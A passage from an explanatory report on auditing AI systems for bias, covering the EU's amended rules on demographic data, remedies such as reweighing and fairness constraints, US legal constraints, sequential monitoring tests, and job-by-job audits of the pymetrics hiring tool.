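European law now lets auditors use actual demographic data in more cases. The EU's AI Act of 2024 already let providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, process special categories of data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act and has been in force since 27 July 2026, replaced that provision with a new Article 4a. The new article extends the permission to organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. The regulation's preamble gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits and can exclude some groups from public services.

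The exception applies only where the processing is strictly necessary, and an organisation that relies on it has to meet six conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
- technical limits prevent re-use, and the data are pseudonymised and secure
- only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls
- no other party receives or can access the data
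- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
- its records explain why it needed the data.

The EU's data protection authorities had asked for tight limits of this kind in a January 2026 opinion, according to the National Law Review. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the equivalent conditions in the original act into questions for recruiters, such as whether they log who opened the data and have disabled downloads.

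The wider exception gives recruitment firms a clearer legal route to compare applicants by ethnicity. They still have to get the data, and applicants can decline to answer. The exception also does not require anyone to test for bias. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to examine their data for bias, but the rules for systems used in areas such as employment and essential services now start on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

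The ban on access by other parties could seriously hinder independent audits. Read literally, it would stop the firm from giving applicants' ethnicity to a university or a campaign group, and perhaps even to an auditor it had hired. The firm could run the auditor's code itself and hand over only the totals, as the Dutch statistics office did, but the auditor would then have to trust that the firm had used the right records. The duty to delete the data also prevents anyone from later repeating the test on the same people.

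## How can a disparity be reduced once it is found?

An organisation that has measured a disparity still has to work out what caused it. The housing model, for example, overlooked disabled applicants because it relied on rent arrears. Giving disabled applicants a lower cut-off would get more of them an interview, but the model would still predict poorly which of them were about to lose their homes.

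| Cause | What an auditor might see | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The group is rare in the training records and the model makes more errors on it | Collect more records |
| Target | The gap changes when the auditor uses a better measure of the outcome | Predict something else |
| Proxy | The gap shrinks when the developer removes one variable, and accuracy barely changes | Drop or replace the variable |
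| Threshold | People just above the cut-off turn out differently in each group | Recalibrate the scores or move the cut-off |
| Human process | The scores are even but the final decisions are not | Change the forms, filters or instructions |

An auditor's first guess about the cause of a disparity can be wrong. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) found that one online lender's model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of women. The obvious repair in that case is to correct the risk estimates, which equalizing approval rates would not do.

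### Reweighing the training data

Technical remedies act before, during or after training. Reweighing, devised by Kamiran and Calders, acts before it. Each training record gets a weight:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

Each record's weight is the share of records that would have its combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the share that actually has it. Suppose group A has 600 people and 420 favourable outcomes, and group B has 400 people and 160 favourable outcomes. Overall, 58 per cent of outcomes are favourable, so B's favourable cases get a weight of 0.4 × 0.58 / 0.16 = 1.45.

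| | Records | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, favourable | 420 | 0.83 | 348 |
| A, unfavourable | 180 | 1.40 | 252 |
| B, favourable | 160 | 1.45 | 232 |
| B, unfavourable | 240 | 0.70 | 168 |

After weighting, 58 per cent of each group has a favourable outcome. During training, a mistake on one of B's favourable cases counts about twice as much as one on an unfavourable case from B. The method does not change any records, and *BiMi Sheets* (2025) notes that it works with any model that accepts weights.

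Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reweighting is not Harmless* that, in a standard logistic regression that includes group membership, reweighting moves each group's predictions towards the overall average. In the example, a member of A with a predicted chance of 60 per cent would drop to about 47 per cent, and a member of B with 45 per cent would rise to about 63 per cent. This may be a fair correction if prejudice shaped the old outcomes, but if those outcomes were accurate, the model now misjudges both people.

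Reweighing the training data moves each group's outcome rate to the overall average, and the smaller group's rate moves further because the larger group dominates that average. Ionescu and colleagues simulated 3,000 data sets in which 13.5 per cent of a minority had an illness, compared with 10 per cent of the majority. The minority made up a fifth of the population. Reweighing raised the share of the minority's cases that the model missed from 30.7 to 36.8 per cent, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The gap in miss rates between the groups narrowed, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from the model missing more of the minority's cases. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy and the gap would have considered the reweighing a success.

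The simulated records were correct by design. Ionescu and colleagues point out that if doctors under-record an illness in a minority group, as may happen with postpartum depression, the same method could move the predictions in the right direction.

### Changing how the model learns

Training normally minimises a model's errors. A developer can add a fairness constraint, for example that approval rates may differ by at most ten percentage points. Software often handles the limit as a penalty and minimises

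error rate + λ × disparity

A training program can reduce a disparity by minimising the error rate plus λ times the gap between groups, where a larger λ gives the gap more weight. Suppose one model has an error rate of 10 per cent and a gap of 20 percentage points, and another has an error rate of 11 per cent and a gap of 8 points. With λ = 0.05 the totals are 0.110 and 0.114, so the program prefers the first model. With λ = 0.1 they are 0.120 and 0.118, so it prefers the second. The program trains a model, measures the gap, raises λ if the gap is over the limit, and trains again. Agarwal and colleagues showed in 2018 how to do this through a series of ordinary training runs in which some mistakes are given more weight than others.

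Adversarial debiasing trains two models against each other. The first predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan. The second, called the adversary, predicts the applicant's group from the first model's score alone. Each round of training adjusts the adversary to predict the group better, then adjusts the first model to predict repayment well while making the adversary less accurate. If even a good adversary can do no better than chance, the scores contain almost no information about group membership, and selection rates will be similar. If the adversary also receives the true outcome, the procedure pushes the groups' error rates together instead. A weak adversary can miss group information in the scores, so the auditor still has to test the finished model.

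### Separate thresholds for each group

Developers can also set a different cut-off for each group without changing the model. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed a method for this in 2016, in which the developer calculates each group's true positive rate at every possible cut-off, then picks cut-offs that give the groups the same rate. If the false positive rates must match too, the developer may have to decide some cases at random. Ionescu and colleagues suggest separate cut-offs for equalizing error rates, but did not test them.

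In the housing test, the model put 60 disabled applicants and 340 others in the top 400. The city could give disabled applicants more of those places and fill them with the next-highest scores. Suppose this happened:

| Places for disabled / other applicants | True positive rate, disabled | True positive rate, others | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 340 | 35% | 60% | 0.71 |
| 90 / 310 | 47.5% | 57% | 0.86 |
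| 110 / 290 | 55% | 55% | 0.66 |

The results in the middle row meet both of the city's pass marks for group differences. Those in the last row equalise the true positive rates but fail on the impact ratio, because the other applicants are now selected at a much lower rate.

The number of at-risk households in the top 400 also rises, from 210 to 217 and then 220. This can happen because the model had underestimated the risk of disabled applicants, so those it narrowly excluded were at higher risk than the other applicants it narrowly included. With accurate scores, giving places to applicants below a single cut-off instead of those above it would have lowered the total.

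### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

A less discriminatory alternative is another model or rule that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. The concept comes from American disparate-impact cases, which have three steps. The plaintiff shows that a practice harms one group more than others. The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that would meet the need with less harm. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that companies should have to search for these alternatives, since plaintiffs rarely have the data or the means to build rival models.

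Alternatives are common because equally accurate models can make their mistakes on different people. Suppose five men and five women apply for a loan, and three of each would repay. A model that wrongly refuses two of the women, and makes no other mistake, approves three men and one woman. A second model wrongly refuses one man and one woman, so it approves two of each. Both are 80 per cent accurate. Computer scientists call the existence of such equally accurate but different models "model multiplicity". Retraining on a different random sample of the records can be enough to produce a model that makes different mistakes.

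The simplest search for a less discriminatory model, called drop-one, removes one input at a time and retrains the model. A wider search also varies the settings and the treatment of missing values, keeps every candidate that is accurate enough, and picks the one with the smallest disparity on records outside the training data. An independent monitor found less discriminatory models this way at the online lender Upstart. The developer should test the chosen model on a third set of records, because the best of many candidates usually does worse on new records than on those used to choose it.

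In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) searched 100 versions of each model for one with a smaller selection gap. On census data, the chosen version's gap on new records was 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average version's. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, also became slightly more useful, while logistic regression became less useful. On a much smaller German credit data set, where the gap was already tiny, no reduction was statistically significant.

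Even with random forests, the model selected in the searches on census data had the smallest gap on new records less than 40 per cent of the time. A company that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues conclude that it may be unwise to punish companies for this. That seems right, because otherwise the safest course would be not to search.

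Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, devised a rule for when a developer should stop retraining a model in search of a smaller disparity. If each training run is an independent draw, the 61st model has a one in 61 chance of beating the best of the first 60. If the best gap so far is 12 points, the next model can remove at most 12, so the expected gain is at most 12/61, or about 0.2 points. The actual rule uses a more cautious bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it. The developer stops when that bound falls below the gain that would justify the cost of another run.

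In tests by Hays and colleagues on public credit and housing data, the disparity often varied by about 20 per cent between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 per cent. After about 60 models, each additional model brought an improvement of only hundredths of a per cent. However, the training samples had only 3,000 records, and Hays and colleagues expect models trained on a bank's much larger data sets to vary less.

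### What limits the search?

A company that argues no better model exists may be wrong, even if equal selection rates would reduce accuracy. For the lender whose groups had base rates of 80 and 50 per cent, equal selection rates would force at least 300 mistakes in 2,000 decisions, limiting accuracy to 85 per cent. The lender's own model is 87 per cent accurate, so the lender could truthfully say that equal rates would reduce accuracy. But if all 260 of the model's mistakes were wrongful refusals in A or wrongful approvals in B, the gap in selection rates would be 4 points instead of 30, without any loss of accuracy.

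Laufer and colleagues prove that, in general, the trade-off rules out equal rates only when the existing model is already more accurate than a certain level, which they think few real models reach. The proof assumes that somebody knows who would repay, so it does not show that a developer can train a model that has equal rates and is as accurate as the existing one.

Deciding whether any less discriminatory alternative exists has been proved NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. With only 50 types of applicant, there are about a thousand trillion ways to accept some types and refuse the rest. However, a company that knew the applicant population well could efficiently get very close to the smallest possible disparity, so the difficulty of finding the very best model is a poor reason to keep a much worse one.

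Companies have a stronger objection to alternatives that perform well only on old data. Anyone who holds the records can build a model that memorises who repaid, and it will beat the company's model on those records. Laufer and colleagues therefore require that an alternative can reasonably be projected to be at least as accurate on future applicants and to have a significantly smaller disparity. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a statistical test of whether an alternative exists, but it uses a stricter definition that requires the alternative to be at least as accurate for each group.

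### What does mitigation cost in accuracy?

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared several remedies on 20,000 loan applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. It measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. Random guessing scores 0.5. The impact ratio compares a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic group with other applicants.

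| Model | AUC | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no remedy | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network, no remedy | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| After adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

Reweighing raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 0.011. Adversarial debiasing produced a model that was 2.7 points less accurate than the plain neural network but more accurate than the logistic regression, with a much better ratio than either. A bank that switched from the logistic regression to the debiased model would have improved both accuracy and the ratio.

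There is good evidence that a disparity can be reduced with little loss of accuracy, but it comes from one lender. AUC also does not measure financial losses, and a small drop in accuracy near the cut-off might be expensive. Where the records are biased, some of the apparent loss of accuracy occurs only because the model no longer repeats past mistakes.

Lenders often refuse to accept even a small loss in a model's performance to reduce a disparity. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and consultants who work on discrimination in American lending. Most of those who described a remedy used drop-one. A few described training thousands of candidate models and accepting a performance loss of 1 or 2 per cent. Other firms tolerated no loss, and one interviewee recalled modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in AUC as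 meaningful. Another complained that firms let a model's performance slip by 2.5 or 5 per cent over time before retraining it, yet would not accept the same loss to reduce a disparity. That inconsistency is hard to defend, although the firms can reply that retraining also costs money.

### Is the remedy itself discrimination?

Most of these remedies use the protected trait, and doing so may itself be disparate treatment. In the leading American case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because few Black candidates would have been promoted. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of the white firefighters who stood to be promoted. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Barocas and Selbst read the ruling to mean that an employer may look for disparate impact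 while designing a test. On their reading, once the employer has begun to hire with a model, it may correct the model only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact suit.

The objection applies more strongly to some remedies than to others:

| Remedy | Where the protected trait is used |
|---|---|
| Group-specific thresholds | In every decision |
| Reweighing, fairness constraints, adversarial debiasing | In training, though the finished model need not receive it |
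| Search for an alternative | In choosing between finished models |
| New target or process | Only in testing for the disparity |

One reply is that New Haven's firefighters had already taken the exam, whereas nobody has a result to lose before a model is launched. Another is that a developer who picks the least discriminatory of several models still applies one rule to everybody. One lender's lawyers approved a wide search for such models for roughly this reason, according to an engineer whom Black and colleagues interviewed. Black and colleagues reject the common industry view that developers are not allowed to use protected traits at all while building a model.

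Defenders can also cite *Students for Fair Admissions*, the 2023 ruling against race-based university admissions. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) notes that universities may still recruit on race-neutral criteria that correlate with race. A critic could answer that a company that prefers one neutral model because of its racial effects has still chosen on the basis of race. The defenders' replies do not fully resolve this objection.

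The US government has taken the critics' side. In April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) moved to join a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. It argued that requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The federal consumer finance regulator also removed disparate impact from its equal-credit rules, effective 21 July 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Lenders may still face lawsuits, because courts have consistently read the underlying statute as covering disparate impact, as Black and colleagues note. But a lender that expects no action from the regulator has less reason to search.

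Fear of the objection already makes remedies worse. Many of the lenders interviewed kept demographic data, and even test results, away from the people who built the models. One engineer said that modellers "would just be told to change the model" without learning what was wrong with it. Another firm gave its modellers an automatic bias estimator but limited how often they could run it, in case repeated use indirectly revealed the demographic data.

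For an American employer or lender, setting separate thresholds by race is the hardest remedy to defend legally. The safest technical remedy is probably to search for a less discriminatory model before launch and document the search. The remedy in the housing example is easier to defend, because the Americans with Disabilities Act does not let people without a disability sue over better treatment of those who have one.

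### Changing the target, the process or the plan

The remedies with the least legal risk often involve no fairness algorithm. If a model predicts the wrong thing, the developer can change what it predicts. A US health algorithm, for instance, predicted patients' costs when hospitals wanted to know who was ill. The housing vendor could use the schools' lists to count families who sleep on relatives' sofas as homeless. It could also add information that the model lacks, such as a recent long stay in hospital, which would probably work better than deleting rent arrears, since arrears may predict homelessness well for everyone else.

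Other repairs change how people work with the model and do not require a new one. The city could require clerks to fill in the optional fields on paper forms, or let hospital social workers refer patients directly for an interview. The city council could remove the age and gender filters from ordinary searches in the Barcelona job-matching service. The auditor should measure the effect of these changes in the same way, because a referral scheme, for example, can favour people who already have a social worker.

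An organisation should abandon a system when the outcome cannot be measured without serious bias, or when the remaining errors are too harmful to accept. Amsterdam reweighted a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate, but abandoned it after finding new disparities in a pilot. The organisation still has to make the decisions somehow, and it should test the replacement as strictly as the model.

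## How is a system monitored after deployment?

The housing model could pass every test before launch and still become unfair within a year. A factory closure might bring in applicants who have just lost their jobs but whose records do not yet show it. The vendor might release an update, or officers who have come to trust the ranking might stop reading the notes on low-ranked households. The city's decisions also shape the data used to train the next version.

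### Drift and feedback loops

A change in a model's performance over time is called drift. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) measured drift at hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers trained models on operations from 2013 to predict which patients would die, return to hospital or get pneumonia within 30 days. They checked the models every quarter until 2023, on about 1.6 million more operations. The accuracy gap between men and women widened for all three outcomes. For pneumonia, accuracy also fell faster for Black patients than for white ones.

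Updates did not reliably narrow the gaps between men and women. Davis and colleagues also tested versions that a program recalibrated whenever the scores drifted from outcomes in the whole patient population. This brought the accuracy gap almost back to its starting level for readmission, slowed its growth for deaths and made no clear difference for pneumonia. It also improved the calibration of the pneumonia scores more for men, who were 91 per cent of the cases, than for women, so in later years the calibration gap was wider than in the model that was never updated. The study was exploratory and did not correct for its many comparisons, but it is a good reason to test every update separately for each group, including updates meant only to improve accuracy. Gaps can also change without an update, as the narrowing gender gap in Barcelona did.

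Feedback loops are harder to notice. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, warn that a system that is fair in a one-off test may reinforce old biases as it interacts with people. Suppose a welfare office receives equal numbers of claims from the north and south of a city, and one in ten claims from each area contains an error. The office investigates 60 claims in the north and 40 in the south, and finds six errors in the north and four in the south. If it divides next year's investigations in proportion to the errors found, it will choose 60 and 40 again, and the imbalance will persist. If it sends most inspectors to the area where they found more errors, the imbalance will grow.

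The housing model could have the opposite problem. Households it ranks high may get flats and so never enter a shelter. If the vendor retrains the model without allowing for this, the model will learn that such households are at low risk.

### What to log and how often to check

In Barcelona, the job-matching service did not record which filters its analysts used or who was missing from the search results. It also did not systematically collect what happened after a shortlist reached the employer. Galdón-Clavell could therefore measure disparities but not trace them to the software, the analysts or the mix of candidates. To avoid this, the housing city should store the following for every application:

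- the date, the model version and the cut-off
- the inputs, including which fields were blank
- the score and the rank
- what the officer did, with a reason if the officer departed from the ranking
- the final decision and, later, the outcome.

Demographic data belong in a separate file with tighter access, linked to the rest by a code.

There is no agreed schedule for checking these records. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, list the frequency of monitoring as an open question. A sensible schedule depends on how soon the data arrive and how many people they cover:

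| What to compare between groups | How often |
|---|---|
| Number of applicants, blank fields, average scores | Weekly |
| Selection rates and impact ratios | Monthly, or after each hiring round |
| How often staff overrule the model | Monthly |
| Paired tests on a fixed set of applications | After every change to the model or its settings |
| Error rates, precision and calibration | Quarterly, once outcomes are known |

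Some organisations check more often. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) ran a weekly fairness analysis of a model that flags possible fraud in requests for welfare advances, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. For small groups, however, most of the week-to-week change will be due to chance. The drawback of error rates is delay. The city in the housing example has to wait a year to learn whether a household entered a shelter, so its latest true positive rate describes decisions made a year ago.

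### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Suppose the city tests each month's decisions at the 5 per cent level and the model is fair throughout. Each test has a 95 per cent chance of raising no alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

If a fair system is tested for bias every month on that month's data, at the 5 per cent significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46 per cent in the first year and 84 per cent over three years. Testing all the data since launch each month instead lowers the first-year chance to about 20 per cent, because the tests overlap, but the chance keeps rising for as long as the checks continue.

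A Bonferroni correction for twelve tests would work for one year of monthly testing, but nobody knows in advance how many months the system will run. The city could instead allow a false-alarm rate of 2.5 per cent in the first month and halve it each month after that, so that the total never exceeds 5 per cent. By the twelfth month, though, the permitted rate would be about 0.001 per cent, and the test would detect only very large gaps.

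### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, propose a test that an auditor can check after every decision. It imagines a sceptic who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the system treats two groups differently. Each round uses one decision from each group:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(a − b)]

Here a is 1 if the system approves the applicant from group A and 0 if it refuses, and b is the same for group B. The sceptic chooses the size of the bet, λ, before seeing the decisions. A positive λ is a bet that the system favours A, and a negative one that it favours B. With λ = 0.5, five rounds might go like this:

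| Round | Group A | Group B | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approved | refused | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 2 | approved | approved | 1.0 | 1.50 |
| 3 | refused | approved | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | approved | refused | 1.5 | 1.13 |
| 5 | approved | refused | 1.5 | 1.69 |

If both groups have the same approval rate, wins and losses are equally likely and no betting strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the auditor's wealth ever reaches 1/α times its starting value is then at most α. If the auditor sets α = 0.05 and raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 20 times the starting value, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent, however often the auditor checks and however long the system runs.

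For the lender that approved 80 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B, the sceptic would win 40 per cent of rounds and lose 10 per cent. With a constant bet of 0.5, the wealth would pass 20 after roughly 35 rounds. Smaller gaps take far longer to detect. If the approval rates were 50 and 45 per cent, a bet of 0.5 would lose money in the long run, because a win followed by a loss leaves 75 per cent of the original wealth. The best constant bet would be 0.1, and the alarm would sound after about 1,200 rounds. Since the auditor does not know the gap, Chugg and colleagues start with a bet of zero and adjust it after each round, using the results so far.

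In a comparison on credit, census and insurance data, repeated conventional tests without a correction were occasionally faster than the betting method, but only with false-alarm rates above 50 per cent. With the halving correction, they were usually slower.

The alarm shows that approval rates differ, which may reflect different base rates. The auditor can compare true positive rates instead by running the test only on applicants who turned out to be creditworthy.

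Given enough applicants, a test for exact equality will also raise an alarm over a trivial gap. Chugg and colleagues therefore let the auditor subtract a tolerance from a − b. With a tolerance of five percentage points and λ = 0.5, a win multiplies the sceptic's wealth by 1.475, a tie by 0.975 and a loss by 0.475, so the expected wealth grows only if the gap exceeds five points. The auditor plays one game in each direction and raises the alarm if the wealth in either game reaches 2/α, which is 40 when α = 0.05. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) likewise separates detectable disparities from unacceptable ones, and it also distinguishes certifying a violation from screening for possible violations.

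An auditor who monitors six groups can run one game for each and raise the alarm when the average wealth across the games reaches 20. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that averages of this kind of evidence remain valid without a further correction. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) extends the approach to comparisons that control for other factors, such as whether car insurance costs more for one race after allowing for neighbourhood risk.

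Betting can raise the alarm late, because the sceptic may have lost much of the money by the time a disparity appears. One solution is to start a new test every month while the old ones continue. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) uses such restarts to monitor models that predict which borrowers will pay off a mortgage early. Restarting weakens the guarantee against false alarms. Under one of Xu's rules, they are guaranteed only to be at least 20 months apart on average. Xu also separates two kinds of drift. If more borrowers pay off their mortgages early but the model still ranks borrowers as well as before, the lender can adjust the overall level of its predictions. If the link between scores and outcomes has changed, the model needs a review. Xu did not compare demographic groups, but an auditor could run the same checks on each group separately.

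Sequential tests are not yet standard practice. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) presents them as the right foundation for continuous monitoring, but its evaluation uses simpler thresholds.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

No sequential test can supply missing outcomes, such as whether the 200 group A applicants and 500 group B applicants the lender refused would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to use only accepted applicants when measuring disparities that depend on such outcomes. It describes using a model to predict the missing outcomes, but a model trained on accepted applicants may be wrong about refused ones.

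A random sample is more reliable. Suppose the lender approves a random one in ten of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. That makes 20 people in A, of whom 8 repay, and 50 in B, of whom 5 repay. Each represents ten applicants, so the lender can estimate that it would have refused 80 creditworthy applicants in A and 50 in B. The true positive rates are then 720/800 in A and 450/500 in B, or 90 per cent in both groups. The estimate is rough, because with only 5 repayments out of 50, the true positive rate in B could plausibly be between about 80 and 96 per cent.

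The sample also produces 57 bad loans for the lender and leaves 57 people with debts they cannot pay. The lender could reduce the harm by offering smaller loans, or by drawing more of the sample from people just below the cut-off and weighting each person by one divided by their chance of selection. The sample still provides no data on people with no chance of selection. The betting test can use such weights too. When Chugg and colleagues sampled insurance customers unevenly by region, the test stayed within its false-alarm limit but took longer to detect the disparity.

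Random checks are easier to justify in welfare, where an honest claimant who is checked usually faces a delay and some paperwork. If the office in the earlier example checked 200 random claims in each half of the city, it would find about 20 errors in each and could see that the north was no worse. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department compares the claims its model flags with a stratified random sample, and found the model about three times as effective as the sample at identifying fraud risk in 2024/25. The US tax authority also audits a stratified random sample of returns. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) examines how to combine random audits with audits aimed at the most likely errors.

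### Complaints as a signal

Complaints can reveal a problem that no planned measure covers. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares each group's share of complaints with its share of applicants. Suppose older women are 5 per cent of applicants but file 10 per cent of complaints, twice their share. If they file at most 1.25 times as many complaints per harmful decision as applicants overall, their rate of harm is at least 2/1.25 = 1.6 times the average.

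Dai and colleagues simulated complaints using real mortgage refusals from 2019 at three large American lenders, with 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. They used a betting test to flag groups that made more than 1.2 times their expected share of complaints. When every refused applicant complained, the test flagged its first group after an average of 519 complaints. That group's rate of refusals despite healthy debt levels was about 1.65 times the average. When the threshold was raised to 1.8 times, the test needed almost 10,000 complaints.

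Complaints can miss bias because applicants seldom know how the system treated others. A group will also appear well treated if its members are afraid to complain or have never heard of the complaint form. An unusual number of complaints from one group is a good reason to investigate, but a lack of complaints is weak evidence of fairness.

### Who acts on an alarm

Participants in the NIST workshops said that it was often unclear what the plan was once monitoring had detected an anomaly, as Rao and colleagues report. The city should settle this before launch, with a named person for each kind of alarm. Using the betting test with a tolerance, its plan might be:

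| Signal | Who acts | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden rise in blank fields | Data team | Check the forms and data feeds within two days |
| Wealth reaches 10 (false-alarm risk up to 20 per cent) | Auditor | Look for a cause and warn the head of housing |
| Wealth reaches 40 (up to 5 per cent) | Head of housing | Decide within a week whether to pause or replace the model |
| One confirmed serious error, such as a lost interview for a woman fleeing violence | Any officer | Restore her place and search for similar cases |

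Rolling back to the previous version makes sense if an update caused the disparity. To do this, the city needs a contract that obliges the vendor to keep that version available and to announce changes in advance. If the disparity arose because the applicants changed, the old version may be no better, and the alternative is to switch the model off. Davis and colleagues cite a sepsis model that hospital staff temporarily disabled early in the coronavirus pandemic, after its alerts rose by 43 per cent. For the city, switching off would mean returning to a queue that reaches only about a tenth of the households at risk. It may do less harm to keep a flawed model running for a few weeks while officers interview extra applicants from the disadvantaged group.

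The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) weighs its fairness statistics against the scale of fraud, the safeguards and the delay to claimants before deciding whether its model should continue. These considerations are relevant, but a department that sets no limit beforehand can always conclude that the benefits outweigh the disparity. The city council should therefore set a disparity limit in advance and stop the model if that limit is reached, unless the council itself votes to continue.

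Henzinger and colleagues note that a trusted third party could run the monitor, because monitors do not depend on how a system was built. Galdón-Clavell recommends that deployers take responsibility for continuous monitoring, with independent firms supporting the analysis, and that separate audits continue alongside it. Even where the law makes the provider responsible for post-market monitoring, as in the EU, the deployer has to be involved because it holds most of the data on applicants and decisions.

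Fixing the model does not help people who have already been passed over. The city can use its logs to rerun past applications through the corrected version and offer interviews to households that should have had one, starting with those at most urgent risk of losing their homes.

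## What have audits of hiring systems found?

Employers and vendors rarely share their records, so few outsiders have audited a hiring system in use. Tests that send invented résumés to language models show how a model might behave, but not what happens to real applicants. Two studies from 2026 followed real applicants, one through a vendor that screened candidates for 156 employers and the other through Barcelona's job-matching service. In both studies, the results looked fair overall but unfair when broken down.

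### How pymetrics screened applicants

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from the vendor pymetrics for December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions, mostly at large companies. Pymetrics had applicants play 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, trust and processing speed, and did not read their résumés.

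To build a model for a job, pymetrics took the game results of at least 50 people who already did that job for the employer, added random profiles from its database, and trained the model to tell the two groups apart. Applicants who played like current staff got higher scores. This method risks teaching the model whatever else current staff have in common. Pymetrics tried to remove disparities from each model before using it.

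Pymetrics recommended the roughly 58 per cent of applicants who scored at least 0.5 out of 1. Bommasani and colleagues treat the rest as rejected, because positions drew 2,404 applications on average and recruiters could not have read them all. That is a reasonable assumption, but some employers sorted applicants into three or five bands instead of two, and the records do not show which applicants were hired.

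Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio, for Black applicants compared with white applicants, is 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. Researchers at pymetrics had published a similar result.

### How pooling hides a disparity

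Those figures combine jobs that have little to do with each other. An invented example with two jobs shows the problem:

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Black rate / white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job X | 180 of 300 (60%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Job Y | 30 of 100 (30%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs pooled | 210 of 400 (52.5%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.05 |

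In each job, the selection rate for Black applicants is three-quarters of the rate for white applicants, but when the jobs are combined, the rate for Black applicants is slightly higher. This is because most Black applicants applied for job X, where most applicants are accepted, while most white applicants applied for job Y, where most are rejected. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

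Testing each job separately makes disparities harder to detect, because each test includes fewer applicants. The z-test described earlier gives 3.6 for job X but only 1.8 for job Y, so an auditor who requires both a low ratio and statistical significance would flag X and clear Y. The auditor can, however, combine the evidence without pooling the applicants. Job X selected 65 per cent of everyone who applied. At that rate it would have selected 195 of its 300 Black applicants, 15 more than it did. The same calculation for job Y gives a shortfall of 7.5. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test compares the total shortfall of 22.5 with what chance would produce, and gives a z of about 3.8. The test is most useful for an employer with many small jobs, none of which has enough applicants to give a statistically significant result on its own.

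Bommasani and colleagues reject a pooled figure for a vendor with 156 clients because US guidelines on employee selection were written with a single employer's jobs in mind. In Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, they give the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

### The results job by job

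Bommasani and colleagues tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. The table counts the positions that failed both the four-fifths rule and the significance test, after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

| Group | Positions tested | Positions with disparate impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
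| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

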